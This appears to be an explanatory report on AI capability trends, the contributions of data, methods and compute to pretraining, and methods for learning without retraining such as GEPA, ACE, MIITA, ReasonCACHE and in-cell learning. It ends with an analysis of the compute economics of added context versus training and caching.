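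The industry trend also combines labs that sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI results by developer. OpenAI's scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credit the late 2025 speedup to coding agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning reached Anthropic later. If so, each lab has sped up once, for the same reason, and progress has not kept accelerating. The data are sparse, however, and Anthropic could have benefited from both RL and coding agents.

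Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve when the loss stays the same. Using the same 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. So about half of their progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) came from something other than better text prediction.

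Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for closed models. Some developers of open models also train on the outputs of stronger closed models, and could have gained abilities that way without paying for the research behind them.

Progress at a fixed pretraining loss can still take a lot of training compute, because RL is itself a form of training. Even longer reasoning at inference usually depends on RL, which teaches the model to make good use of the extra tokens.

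### Compute, data and methods

Developers can lower a model's loss without more compute by finding better training text and better designs for the network and the training program. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate these two sources of improvement.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the earliest text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

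They judged the results by the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss can't be compared between models that learned from different data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44, or about 1.9-fold a year.

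This can be set beside the fivefold annual growth in training compute. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of improvement | Growth per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 5-fold | 72% |
| Better data | 1.5-fold | 18% |
| Better models | 1.24-fold | 10% |

The division is only a rough guide, because it combines compute growth at the frontier with efficiency gains measured on tiny models. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a million times as much compute as the largest models in the experiment.

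Patel and Han expect careful selection of data to matter less at large scale. A large network can absorb almost any text, whereas a small one has little capacity to waste on bad text. Strict selection also leaves less text, and training on it dozens of times gives worse results than training once on a larger, lower-quality collection. This is a bigger problem at the frontier, where developers may train a model on up to 100 times as much text as Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends for its size.

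The experiment probably understates the value of better models, for a different reason. Patel and Han explain that much of the research on network design has made it possible to use more compute. Large runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and changes that prevent this do little for a small model. Without those changes, training compute couldn't have grown fivefold a year, so some of the 72% in the table should be credited to better methods.

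The experiment also leaves out synthetic data and RL, which both matter a great deal in current models. But it shows that developers can get considerably more from the same compute, at least at small scale.

Separating the effects of compute and methods is just as hard for a single frontier model. Anthropic's Mythos seemed to be a jump in ability, particularly on agentic tasks. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cause might have been an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't keep repeating.

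### Did the returns match the scaling laws?

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads OpenAI's figures as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, but wants to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Compute data is needed to measure returns to training, which are improvements per unit of compute, and OpenAI published only losses and dates.

If the loss falls in proportion to compute to the power of −0.05, as in the 2020 scaling law, reducing it from 0.91 to 0.76 takes roughly 37 times as much compute, or a little over two years of fivefold annual growth. GPT-4 came out three years and eight months before OpenAI published its figures, long enough for compute to grow about 370-fold at the same rate. On the 2020 curve, that growth would have reduced the loss to 0.68, and better data and methods should have reduced it further.

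OpenAI's loss has therefore improved less than a simple extrapolation from GPT-4 would suggest. Returns may have been lower than the law predicts, since the exponent comes from a different kind of text and the 2020 formula lets loss fall toward zero, whereas OpenAI's code certainly contains some unpredictability that no model can eliminate. But OpenAI may also have increased its pretraining compute much more slowly than fivefold a year, as gw's account implies. Knowing the training compute of each of the 13 models would largely settle the question, but OpenAI has not disclosed it.

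The stronger claim of 2024 has therefore been neither proven nor refuted. Many people concluded from it that further pretraining was hardly worth the money, and that conclusion has held up badly. OpenAI's models reached substantially lower loss in 2026. Their capability scores had already risen by about 20 points while the loss barely changed, and much of that gain came from RL. A lab that had stopped training in 2024 would now be selling a model far behind its competitors'.

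## How can a model learn without retraining?

Even a lab that trains a new model every few months can't teach it everything its customers will need. Suppose a company wants an agent to handle refunds in its own order software, which no outside model saw in training. A refund above $200 fails with "error 17" unless the agent first calls a function named request_approval and passes on the code it returns. The order search shows only 20 results unless the agent asks for the next page. A new employee would learn both rules in a morning. An agent can also learn them after release, through methods that differ mainly in where they store the rules, which can be the input, a database, a set of stored vectors or the model's weights.

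### Examples in the input

The simplest method is to include a few solved refund cases in the agent's input. Someone at the company writes them, the software puts them in front of every request, and they affect the answer through attention.

In each layer, the network computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To process a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far to give each of those tokens a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, each proportional to the exponential of its score, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The keys and values are the intermediate results that the KV cache stores.

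Suppose one of the pasted cases contains "error 17" followed by a call to request_approval. Earlier layers have added some information about the preceding token to each token's representation, so the key at request_approval can match the query from a later "error 17". If request_approval scores 4 higher than each of 20 other tokens, it gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 20), or about 73%, of the weight. Its value then dominates the average, and request_approval becomes a likely next output. Researchers call this pattern an induction head. The network learned the general procedure for finding what followed last time during training, and it gets the particular fact from the input.

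Some researchers describe the process as a hidden weight update. After attention, each layer sends its result through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the examples, and a + d the output with them. The MLP starts by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that adding the examples has the same effect as leaving them out and changing W:

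W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

ΔW is the product of one column and one row, so it has the same form as the smallest possible LoRA add-on. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token position and to more realistic layers, where the context also changes a bias vector. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends it to complete models in the Llama and Gemma families.

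No program computes ΔW, and because it depends on a and d, it is different for every token. A ΔW that reproduces the effect of the examples on one refund would be wrong for the next. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates* confirms that its updates don't combine into a single update that could replace the context for every query. The equation would also hold if the pasted examples were useless, since it only restates whatever change attention made. The paper also writes the updates as steps of gradient descent on a specially constructed loss, which links them more closely to ordinary training but doesn't guarantee better answers either. The result still helps explain why a few examples can act like light fine-tuning, and why the effect ends when the examples leave the input.

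### Memory outside the model

The company can't paste every past refund into every request. With an external memory, the software saves each finished case in a database, along with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new request arrives, the software computes its embedding, finds the closest saved cases and adds only those to the input. The model then learns from them in context, as before. Hou and colleagues trace how these systems developed from retrieval over a fixed, read-only collection into memories that an agent also writes to and keeps between sessions.

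The model itself can select what to save. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, one of the methods compared in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model keeps a running document of strategies and reusable code and revises it after each task. After a few failed refunds, the document might contain a short program that requests approval before issuing a refund.

Text memories help only if the model can work out what an old case implies for a new one, and small models are often bad at this. *MIITA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory for small models that saves the correction a case calls for instead of the case itself.

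For each example with a known right answer, the system runs the model and looks at the vector that the last layer produces at each token of the answer. An output matrix W turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector should move in the direction

Wᵀ(e − p)

to make the right token more likely, where p is the list of probabilities the model gave and e has a 1 for the right token and 0 everywhere else. MIITA averages this direction over the answer and stores it with a retrieval key, which is an average of the model's internal vectors for the request. Mathematically, the direction is a gradient. But the formula gives it directly, so the system doesn't have to work backwards through the network.

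If two examples need nearly the same correction, the system merges them, even if their texts look very different. A complaint in German and an internal note in English might both need a push towards request_approval, and one stored direction could serve both. This saves more space than merging similar texts would. Among pairs of training examples, the similarity of the requests correlated only weakly (0.18) with the similarity of the corrections.

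When a new request arrives, MIITA searches its stored directions for ones with matching keys and for ones that would make the model's prediction more certain. It combines the best four, scales down the result, and adds it to the last layer's vectors while the model writes its answer. It then removes the addition but keeps the stored directions.

Li and colleagues gave MIITA storage equal to 1% of the training data. On a sequence of 15 instruction-following tasks, a model with 0.6 billion parameters finished with an average score of 40.6. The best competing method scored 37.9, and fine-tuning on one task after another with LoRA scored 31.2. Finding the right memory was at least as important as having it, since the score was 28.9 when the system picked directions at random and 47.3 when it picked them with knowledge of the right answer.

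Storing what a model learns in an external memory doesn't always prevent forgetting. Scores on earlier tasks fell by 4.9 points on average as the model learned later ones, even though its weights never changed. The system probably lost some older corrections when it merged and deleted directions to stay within its budget.

MIITA's lead depended on that tight storage budget. With practically unlimited storage, a method that keeps old examples and retrains the model on them did best. MIITA also needs labelled examples and access to the model's internal vectors. Li and colleagues tested it on models of at most 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model would have less to gain from MIITA because it is much better at using text.

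### Instructions that the model revises

A saved case shows what happened once, while an instruction such as "call request_approval before any refund above $200" is much shorter and covers every similar case. However, someone has to work out the rule from the failures.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automated this. The program starts with a plain instruction and a set of practice tasks. It runs the agent on a few of them and collects the full record, including the agent's reasoning, function calls and any error messages. A language model reads the record and rewrites the instruction. If the agent now does better on the same tasks, the program adds the new instruction to a pool and scores it on a larger set of tasks. It repeats these steps until it reaches its limit on attempts.

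Each round starts from an instruction in the pool. GEPA chooses at random among the instructions that do best on at least one task, favouring those that do best on more tasks. It drops an instruction if another is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. This lets it keep one instruction that handles approvals well and another that handles searches well. Always choosing the instruction with the highest average score tends to get the search stuck on small variations of a single idea. On four benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, an open model, from 48.8 to 61.3, compared with 54.9 when the program always revised the instruction with the highest average.

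Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with RL, which reduces each attempt to a score. In GEPA, the model that rewrites the instruction receives details, such as a refund failing with error 17, and can often infer the cause. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score across six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9, while RL raised it to 48.9. RL did better only on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, scoring 38 to GEPA's 32. This may be because it is easier to write down how a particular task works than how to be good at mathematics.

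The headline claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts than RL is a best case from one benchmark. It counts only the 678 attempts GEPA took to find its best instruction. Complete searches took 3,936 attempts on average, about a sixth of the 24,000 that RL used.

A written instruction can also remain useful after the model that produced it is replaced. Instructions that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0, close to the 65.2 it reached with instructions developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The refund company could probably keep most of its rules when it switched to a newer model, whereas a LoRA add-on works only with the weights it modifies.

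In the experiment that came closest to testing unfamiliar software, GPT-4o had to write low-level programs for a new type of AMD processor. Even with ten rounds of error messages and corrections, its programs used only 4.3% of the processor's vector capacity on average. A single written instruction from GEPA raised this to 26.9%. However, GEPA had developed the instruction using the same programs as the test, so it might help less with new ones.

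Small changes to an instruction can also make a model perform much worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed their search to look for harmless-looking additions that would lower the score. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to print the placeholder "final answer" instead of its actual answer. A company that lets a model edit its own instructions should test every new version before using it.

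Rewriting the whole text also risks losing useful details. Zhang and colleagues tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code for simulated apps such as email. When the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens, the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. The researchers call this context collapse. In the refund example, a summary that was too short could leave out the approval rule.

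Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) divides the work into three roles, which the same model can fill. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the Curator turns the lessons into short entries for a playbook. Ordinary code then adds the entries and removes duplicates, so the model never has to rewrite the whole playbook. Each entry has its own identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent, so the system can correct one entry without changing the others.

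Zhang and colleagues tested the methods with DeepSeek's V3.1 model on AppWorld and two financial analysis tests. In some runs the system practised on separate tasks beforehand, and in others it learned during the test by updating its memory after each answer. The table gives average scores.

| Method | When it learned | Had the right answers? | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | | 42.4 | 69.1 |
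| Worked examples in the input | Beforehand | Yes | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| GEPA | Beforehand | Yes | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE | Beforehand | Yes | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE | Beforehand | No | 57.2 | 77.1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | No | 51.9 | 65.4 |
| ACE | During the test | No | 56.1 | 72.9 |

On AppWorld, ACE gained almost as much without the right answers as with them. Software usually reports its own errors, so the agent can tell that a refund failed without anyone grading it. But on one of the finance tests, which involves labeling figures in company reports, ACE's score fell from 70.7 to 67.3 when it learned during the test without the right answers. A wrong label produces no error message, and the system can write false lessons into its playbook.

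Most of the gain seems to come from keeping a detailed list. A version of ACE with no Reflector and only one pass over the practice tasks still scored 55.1 on AppWorld.

These results don't prove that ACE is better than GEPA in general. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that reward detailed knowledge, and they acknowledge that short instructions often work better for other tasks, such as finding and combining facts from several documents. Agrawal and colleagues count GEPA's short instructions as an advantage. For software with hundreds of odd rules, a long playbook is the more natural choice. But the tests used V3.1, a 2025 model, without its reasoning mode, so a current model might start from a higher score and gain less.

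*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets the system revise how it learns. One agent develops skills for turning attempts into useful context, and another applies them. The contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so nobody had to choose a length in advance. The system also reached a higher training accuracy than ACE, which used 4.8 times as many attempts.

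### Learned prefixes

When a model reads an instruction, its frozen weights turn the text into keys and values, and later tokens access the instruction only through these. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) skips the text and trains the keys and values directly. It applies prefix tuning, a technique from 2021, to reasoning.

The developer adds a fixed number of extra key-value pairs to the KV cache in every layer, ahead of those from the real input. These extra pairs can start as random values or as the cache of an actual example. The developer then trains on solved problems as usual, but updates only the added pairs. After training, the system loads them with every request, and the model attends to them as if they came from text.

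For the refund agent, the company could train a prefix on thousands of correctly handled refunds. The prefix would take up no more room in the cache than about a thousand tokens of text, however many refunds it was trained on. But nobody could read it to check whether it contained the approval rule.

A trained prefix can produce outputs that text can't. Attention outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so it can only combine directions those vectors already contain. Text supplies only values that the frozen weights can produce, whereas trained values can point anywhere. Gupta and colleagues use this to compare prefixes with LoRA in a single attention layer. A prefix of m vectors can add at most m new directions. LoRA can add no more than its rank or the number of independent directions in the input, whichever is smaller. A prefix longer than that limit can produce outputs that LoRA can't,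 provided the layer has room for the extra directions. The proof shows only that such prefixes exist, and training might not find them.

In the main experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained a prefix for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions in mathematics, science and logic. With the prefix, the model scored 41.9% on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science exam, which was higher than with LoRA or supervised fine-tuning of all the weights. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, outputs were 34% shorter and accuracy was about 11% better. Gupta and colleagues suspect that a fine-tuned model has to write out the method it learned before using it, while the prefix makes the method available from the start, but they haven't tested this directly.

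The accuracy result is less certain than it sounds, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. An 11% relative improvement would be about 8 more correct answers, which could easily be luck, while 11 percentage points would be about 22, which is much more convincing. On AIME, the prefix left the model's score at about 13%, while fine-tuning lowered it to about 10%. The training data contained no solutions longer than 4,096 tokens, a limit that may have been too short for competition problems.

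Results on easier problems are more encouraging. With the older Llama 2, the prefix needed 59% less training data than LoRA to reach 50% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

ReasonCACHE still needs gradient training, even though the weights stay frozen. Each training token takes a forward pass and a backward pass through the whole network, much as with LoRA. The prefix also stays fixed during use, so learning stops when training does. If the company raised its approval limit from $200 to $500, someone would have to train a new prefix or override the old one with a written instruction.

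### Weights that change after release

In test-time training, a model learns while it is being used. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets the model change the last matrix in some of its MLPs as it reads. The method uses this matrix because every standard model already has it, so there is no need to insert new layers or replace attention.

The system divides the text into chunks of, typically, 512 or 1,024 tokens. It processes each chunk with the current matrix W, and then updates W before the next chunk:

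W ← W + η Σ vzᵀ

Here z is the vector that the matrix receives at each token, v is a target that carries information about the next tokens, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the agent reads in the manual that error 17 calls for request_approval. The update associates the z for "error 17" with a v for what follows it. When a later "error 17" produces a similar z, the changed matrix adds some of that v to the output, which makes request_approval more likely. An induction head does much the same with the KV cache, but the cache grows with the text, while the matrix stays the same size.

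Earlier methods often trained the changing weights to reproduce the current token. Feng and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that this barely raises the score of the correct next token, while training on a target taken from the next token does raise it.

The update still changes the model's weights, using one step of gradient descent on a simple loss. The system can calculate the gradient with one matrix multiplication, whereas TTT-E2E needs a backward pass through the network. The model must first learn to make useful targets, so adding the mechanism takes further training, not just a change of settings. For Qwen3-4B, Feng and colleagues put the mechanism in every sixth layer and continued training on about 35 billion tokens, only about a thousandth of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

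For comparison, an unmodified copy of the model received the same extra training. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, the mechanism raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% with 64,000 tokens of input, and from 74.8% to 77.0% with 128,000. With 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%. The gains are modest and don't last beyond each document, because the system then resets the matrices so that information from one text can't leak into another. The refund agent would get somewhat better at using a long manual, but would have to read it again in the next session.

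In-cell learning makes lasting changes. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, use the fact that developers often release a model in compressed form, with each weight rounded to one of 16 values so that it takes up only 4 bits. Suppose the neighbouring values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so training can move a stored 0.3 anywhere in that gap without changing the rounded value. Liu and colleagues write the weight that the model actually uses as

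w = ŵ + M tanh(u)

where ŵ is the stored value (0.3), M is the distance to the nearer edge of the gap (0.05, minus a small safety margin) and training sets u. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, w can't leave the gap.

The released file therefore stays bit-for-bit identical, and the update goes into a separate file, which is 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for models of around 30 billion parameters. An operator can undo the update by removing that file. This is useful to a company that has tested and approved one exact version of a model. But the test results don't carry over to the updated model, because it runs on different weights and can behave differently.

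Each update is also a small training run. The program adjusts the weights by gradient descent, going through the new facts 24 times and mixing in general text to limit the damage to other abilities. Published versions of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma could then recall 83% to 99% of the facts. Liu and colleagues had checked that the facts were new to most of these models, but not to the three largest.

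They also taught models about unfamiliar Python libraries, which is similar to the refund agent's problem. The gain was 10.7 points for libraries that were largely unfamiliar to the model and 2.7 points for one that was already fairly familiar. Trained models identified the correct parameter names more often than chance. But it is still unclear whether they could use the libraries to write working programs, and an agent that can identify request_approval by name but can't call it correctly would still fail.

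The gaps also fill up with repeated updates. In sequences of updates to a small model, each update left about 78% to 85% of the room available before it. Eventually the operator has to round the weights again, which makes new room but also produces a new file. Other abilities also get worse. Over one series of six updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points.

Both methods avoid repeating pretraining, but neither is strictly retraining-free, because both change the weights that produce the answers. In-Place Test-Time Training changes them temporarily, with every chunk of text, while in-cell learning changes them permanently, although the change does not appear in the released file.

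Which methods a company can use often depends on its access to the model. A customer using a closed model over the internet can supply examples, keep a memory of past cases and revise instructions. The other methods require access to the model's weights or internal vectors, so with a closed model, only the developer can offer them.

| Method | What it stores | Does it need gradients? | Does the learning persist? |
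|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the input | Text, and its keys and values in the KV cache | No | Only while the examples are in the input |
| Text memory, such as Dynamic Cheatsheet | Past cases, strategies and code | No | Yes, until someone or something deletes or overwrites it |
| MIITA | Correction directions and retrieval keys | One simple gradient per saved answer, with no backward pass | Yes, within the storage limit |
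| GEPA | A revised instruction | No | Yes, and it can carry over to other models |
| ACE | A playbook of separate entries | No | Yes |
| ReasonCACHE | Trained keys and values for every layer | Yes, in training before use | Yes, but it stays fixed until someone retrains it |
| In-Place Test-Time Training | Temporary changes to one MLP matrix in every sixth layer | Yes, in preparatory training and in a simple step for each chunk | No, it resets after each document |
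| In-cell learning | A separate file of small weight changes | Yes, in a short training run for each update | Yes, until the operator removes the file |

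## Is learning without retraining cheaper, and would it reduce total demand for compute?

Methods such as GEPA and ACE take far less computation to set up than a pretraining run. If they worked well enough, the industry might seem to need fewer chips. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Training is the main cost of improving AI.
2. Retraining-free methods can produce the same improvement as training.
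3. They cost less to run than the training they replace.
4. People don't spend the savings on using AI more.

The premise about training costs is only partly true, since skipping a final training run saves less than half of a developer's budget. Learning without retraining can improve a model as much as retraining only if the model can learn enough from context. We assume for now that it can.

Researchers who argue that these methods save money mostly write about running costs. *Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company can make its agents much cheaper to run by putting examples in their input, without days of fine-tuning every time it changes their design. Gupta and colleagues make a similar case for ReasonCACHE, which replaces long lists of examples with trained prefixes. Both papers compare ways of doing the same task, but total demand for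 compute also depends on how many tasks people give to AI.

### The break-even point

Suppose the refund company can teach its agent the rules in two ways. It can fine-tune the model on D tokens of past cases, which takes 6ND FLOP once. Or it can add k tokens of instructions and examples to every query, which takes 2Nk FLOP each time. After q queries, both have used the same amount of compute if

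2Nkq = 6ND, or q = 3D/k

The break-even point does not depend on the size of the model. With 10 million tokens of past cases and 10,000 tokens of context per query, fine-tuning takes less compute in total after 3,000 queries. An agent sends a new query for each step of a task, so if a refund takes 12 steps, the company reaches that point after 250 refunds.

D counts every token the training program processes, including repeats. Liu and colleagues' in-cell learning went through new facts 24 times, which would raise the break-even point from 3,000 queries to 72,000. For a single pass, LoRA would lower it to 2,000, because it takes only about 4N FLOP per token. The model must be trained again each time the rules change, so if the company handles only 1,000 queries between changes, keeping the rules in context will always take less compute.

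Producing good context takes compute too. A complete GEPA search took 3,936 attempts on average. If each attempt used 10,000 tokens, the search would take as much compute as fine-tuning on 13 million tokens.

For a pretraining run on 15 trillion tokens, the break-even point is 4.5 billion queries, which a popular service reaches quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites Google's claim that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, which probably includes both input and output. If a typical query has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Google was handling about 133,000 queries a second and would reach 4.5 billion in under ten hours. A model with a hundredth of that traffic would take 39 days.

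This comparison favours pretraining because it assumes that the new model is no bigger than the old one. If the new model has twice as many active parameters, it needs an extra 18,000N FLOP for each 9,000-token query, where N is the size of the old model. Adding 10,000 tokens of context to the old model takes 20,000N, so the new model saves only 2,000N per query. Its training run also takes twice the compute, and the savings offset that only after 90 billion queries. If the new model is more than about 2.1 times as large as the old one, it uses more compute per query than the old model with the added context, so the savings never offset the training run.

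So context can be cheaper than a much larger model if it gives the same improvement. On any heavily used service, though, it ends up costing more within weeks than a new model of the same size or a smaller one trained on more text.

### What caching saves

When many queries begin with the same text, a server can process that text once and reuse the result from the KV cache. If a share h of the context tokens comes from the cache, each query takes about 2Nk(1 − h) FLOP for its context, and the break-even point rises to 3D/(k(1 − h)).

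Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built a benchmark from agentic coding sessions with inputs of up to a million tokens, and more than 95% of the tokens came from the cache. With h at 95%, every break-even point is 20 times higher.

| Training that the context replaces | Tokens processed in training | Break-even without caching | Break-even with 95% cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 10 million | 3,000 queries | 60,000 queries |
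| Fine-tuning, 24 passes | 240 million | 72,000 queries | 1.4 million queries |
| Pretraining, same model size | 15 trillion | 4.5 billion queries | 90 billion queries |

A small company might never send 60,000 queries before its rules change. Google would still reach 90 billion in about eight days.

Coding agents have such high cache hit rates because they resend the same growing conversation at every step. A system that looks up different past cases for each request would reuse much less. The order of the text also matters, because a server can normally reuse a cache only up to the first token that differs.

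The arithmetic also leaves out the time spent reading stored keys and values from memory, which the model has to do for each token it generates, even with caching. Epoch AI calculated this time for Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. For one user, processing 8,000 tokens of input takes about 1 millisecond of the rack's computing time. Reading their keys and values back for a 1,000-token answer takes about 0.5 milliseconds of the rack's memory bandwidth.

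Those figures assume ideal speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its model to real measurements, it found that servers achieved about 65% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their bandwidth. At those rates, the arithmetic takes roughly 1.5 milliseconds and reading memory takes 1.7. Caching eliminates only the arithmetic time. A rack can do arithmetic for one user while it reads memory for another, so if bandwidth is already the bottleneck, caching may not let it serve many more people. Software that generates several tokens per pass reduces the reading but doesn't eliminate it.

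The cache takes up space too. Kimi K2.6 compresses its keys and values heavily and needs only about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. At that rate, a playbook of 10,000 tokens takes 350 megabytes, which is trivial if all of a company's customers share it. Personal memories can't be shared, so if a billion people each had one of 10,000 tokens, the caches would take up 350,000 terabytes. That would fill the HBM of 26,000 GB200 racks, nearly as many as the roughly 27,000 Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

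A sensible operator could move idle caches out of HBM to ordinary memory or disks, or delete them and process the text again when the user came back. But ordinary memory is scarce as well. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) links the growth of cached prompts to the worsening shortage. Caching therefore saves arithmetic but uses scarce memory.

### Teaching a cheap model with an expensive one's examples

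Sarukkai and colleagues tested how much money examples can save, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the teacher and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the student. At October 2025 prices, a million input tokens cost $3 for the teacher and $0.40 for the student.

The teacher first completed a few hundred practice tasks, and the system saved its plans, reasoning and actions. For each of the student's decisions, the system searched these records for similar situations and added the best matches, with a few surrounding steps, to the student's input. The student then proposed its next action three times. If the three proposals agreed, the system carried out the action; otherwise it passed the decision to the teacher. On AppWorld, where different programs can do the same thing, a model judged whether the proposals were equivalent. Nobody trained a model or wrote instructions for particular tasks.

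The tests were 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores, and 168 from AppWorld.

| | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost per task | AppWorld success | AppWorld cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 89% | $0.059 | 83% | $0.59 |
| Student alone | 18% | $0.018 | 28% | $0.05 |
| Student with examples | 87% | $0.026 | 55% | $0.09 |
| Student with examples, and the teacher when the proposals differ | 96% | $0.024 | 66% | $0.17 |

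On ALFWorld, the full system cost 2.5 times less than the teacher and succeeded at least as often. The examples it received probably explain why it did better, since the teacher also improved, to 94%, when it received them. On AppWorld, the system cost 3.5 times less but had only 79% of the teacher's success rate, so each success cost 2.8 times less. Most of the extra failures were on hard tasks. In the hardest of AppWorld's three groups, the system solved 43% of tasks and the teacher solved 71%. A company would have to find and repair the extra failures.

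Sarukkai and colleagues looked at 53 AppWorld tasks that the teacher solved but the student with examples didn't. Using a model as a judge, they attributed 33 of these failures to examples that didn't show an operation the student needed. For instance, one task was to remove songs from a queue, but the student's three examples showed how to read the queue, not how to delete from it.

The savings are relative to running the teacher on every task. The teacher's practice tasks cost $29.50 for 500 tasks on ALFWorld and about $87 for 147 on AppWorld. The savings cover this upfront cost after 843 tasks on ALFWorld and 207 on AppWorld.

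The system saved money even though it processed more text than the teacher alone. It read about 51,000 input tokens per task on ALFWorld, compared with 16,000 for the teacher, and 270,000 on AppWorld, compared with 185,000. The savings came from sending nearly all of those tokens to a model priced at less than a seventh of the teacher's rate. Both models had already been through expensive training, so the experiment tested a way to get more out of existing models. A lab that stopped training would eventually have no better teacher to copy.

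On ALFWorld, the examples more than tripled the student's input at each step but cut the number of steps from 27 to 12, so its total input rose by only about half. Adding more examples soon brought little benefit. Going from four to ten raised accuracy by 1.5 points and the cost by 76%.

Sarukkai and colleagues also fine-tuned the student on ALFWorld, where it reached 94%. The teacher's 500 practice tasks come to about 8.5 million tokens, counting everything it read and wrote at each step. If the fine-tuned student needed as much input as the teacher, it would read about 34,000 fewer tokens per task than the full system. As a rough estimate from the break-even formula, the compute saved would then match the compute used for one pass of training after about 740 tasks, and for three passes after about 2,200. In a batch of a million tasks, fine-tuning would take far less compute.

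But compute may be a small part of the total cost. At the student model's price, 34,000 extra tokens per task cost 1.4 cents, or $14,000 for the million tasks, which is about a month of an engineer's pay. Fine-tuning can easily take an engineer that long. Sarukkai and colleagues couldn't get it to work at all on AppWorld. OpenAI's training service failed on their data, and a fine-tuned Llama model completed none of the tasks. They argue mainly that learning without retraining saves people's time, which is convincing for a company that redesigns its agents every few weeks.

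Their cost figures ignore caching, and including it might change one of their design choices. Looking up new examples at every step cost less than choosing complete examples once at the start (15% of the teacher's cost on AppWorld, compared with 24%) and worked equally well. But examples that stay the same throughout a task are much easier to cache, so choosing them once could be cheaper if the discount for cached tokens is large enough.

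Trained prefixes avoid the problem of long inputs. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, ReasonCACHE scored 44.8 points higher than the best set of worked examples and used 90% less compute at inference. Gupta and colleagues explain that most of the compute for worked examples went into rereading them for each question, whereas the prefix is short and already in the cache. However, using a trained prefix moves much of the compute back into training. Fine-tuning the weights adds no input, so a prefix uses less compute at inference than a fine-tuned model only if it leads to shorter answers, as it did on GPQA Diamond.

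Context is cheaper to run for small jobs and for rules that change often, while training uses less compute for knowledge that stays the same over very many queries. Even when context costs more in total, it has the financial advantage that the lab pays later. A lab has to pay for a training run before the model earns anything, but it pays for extra context only when somebody uses the model and, usually, pays for that use. This could help a company that is short of capital more than it helps one that is short of memory.

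### How much compute inference already takes

Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or 40% of its compute budget. If the company had skipped a $490 million training run like Grok 4's and relied on longer contexts instead, an 18% increase in inference costs would have cancelled the saving.

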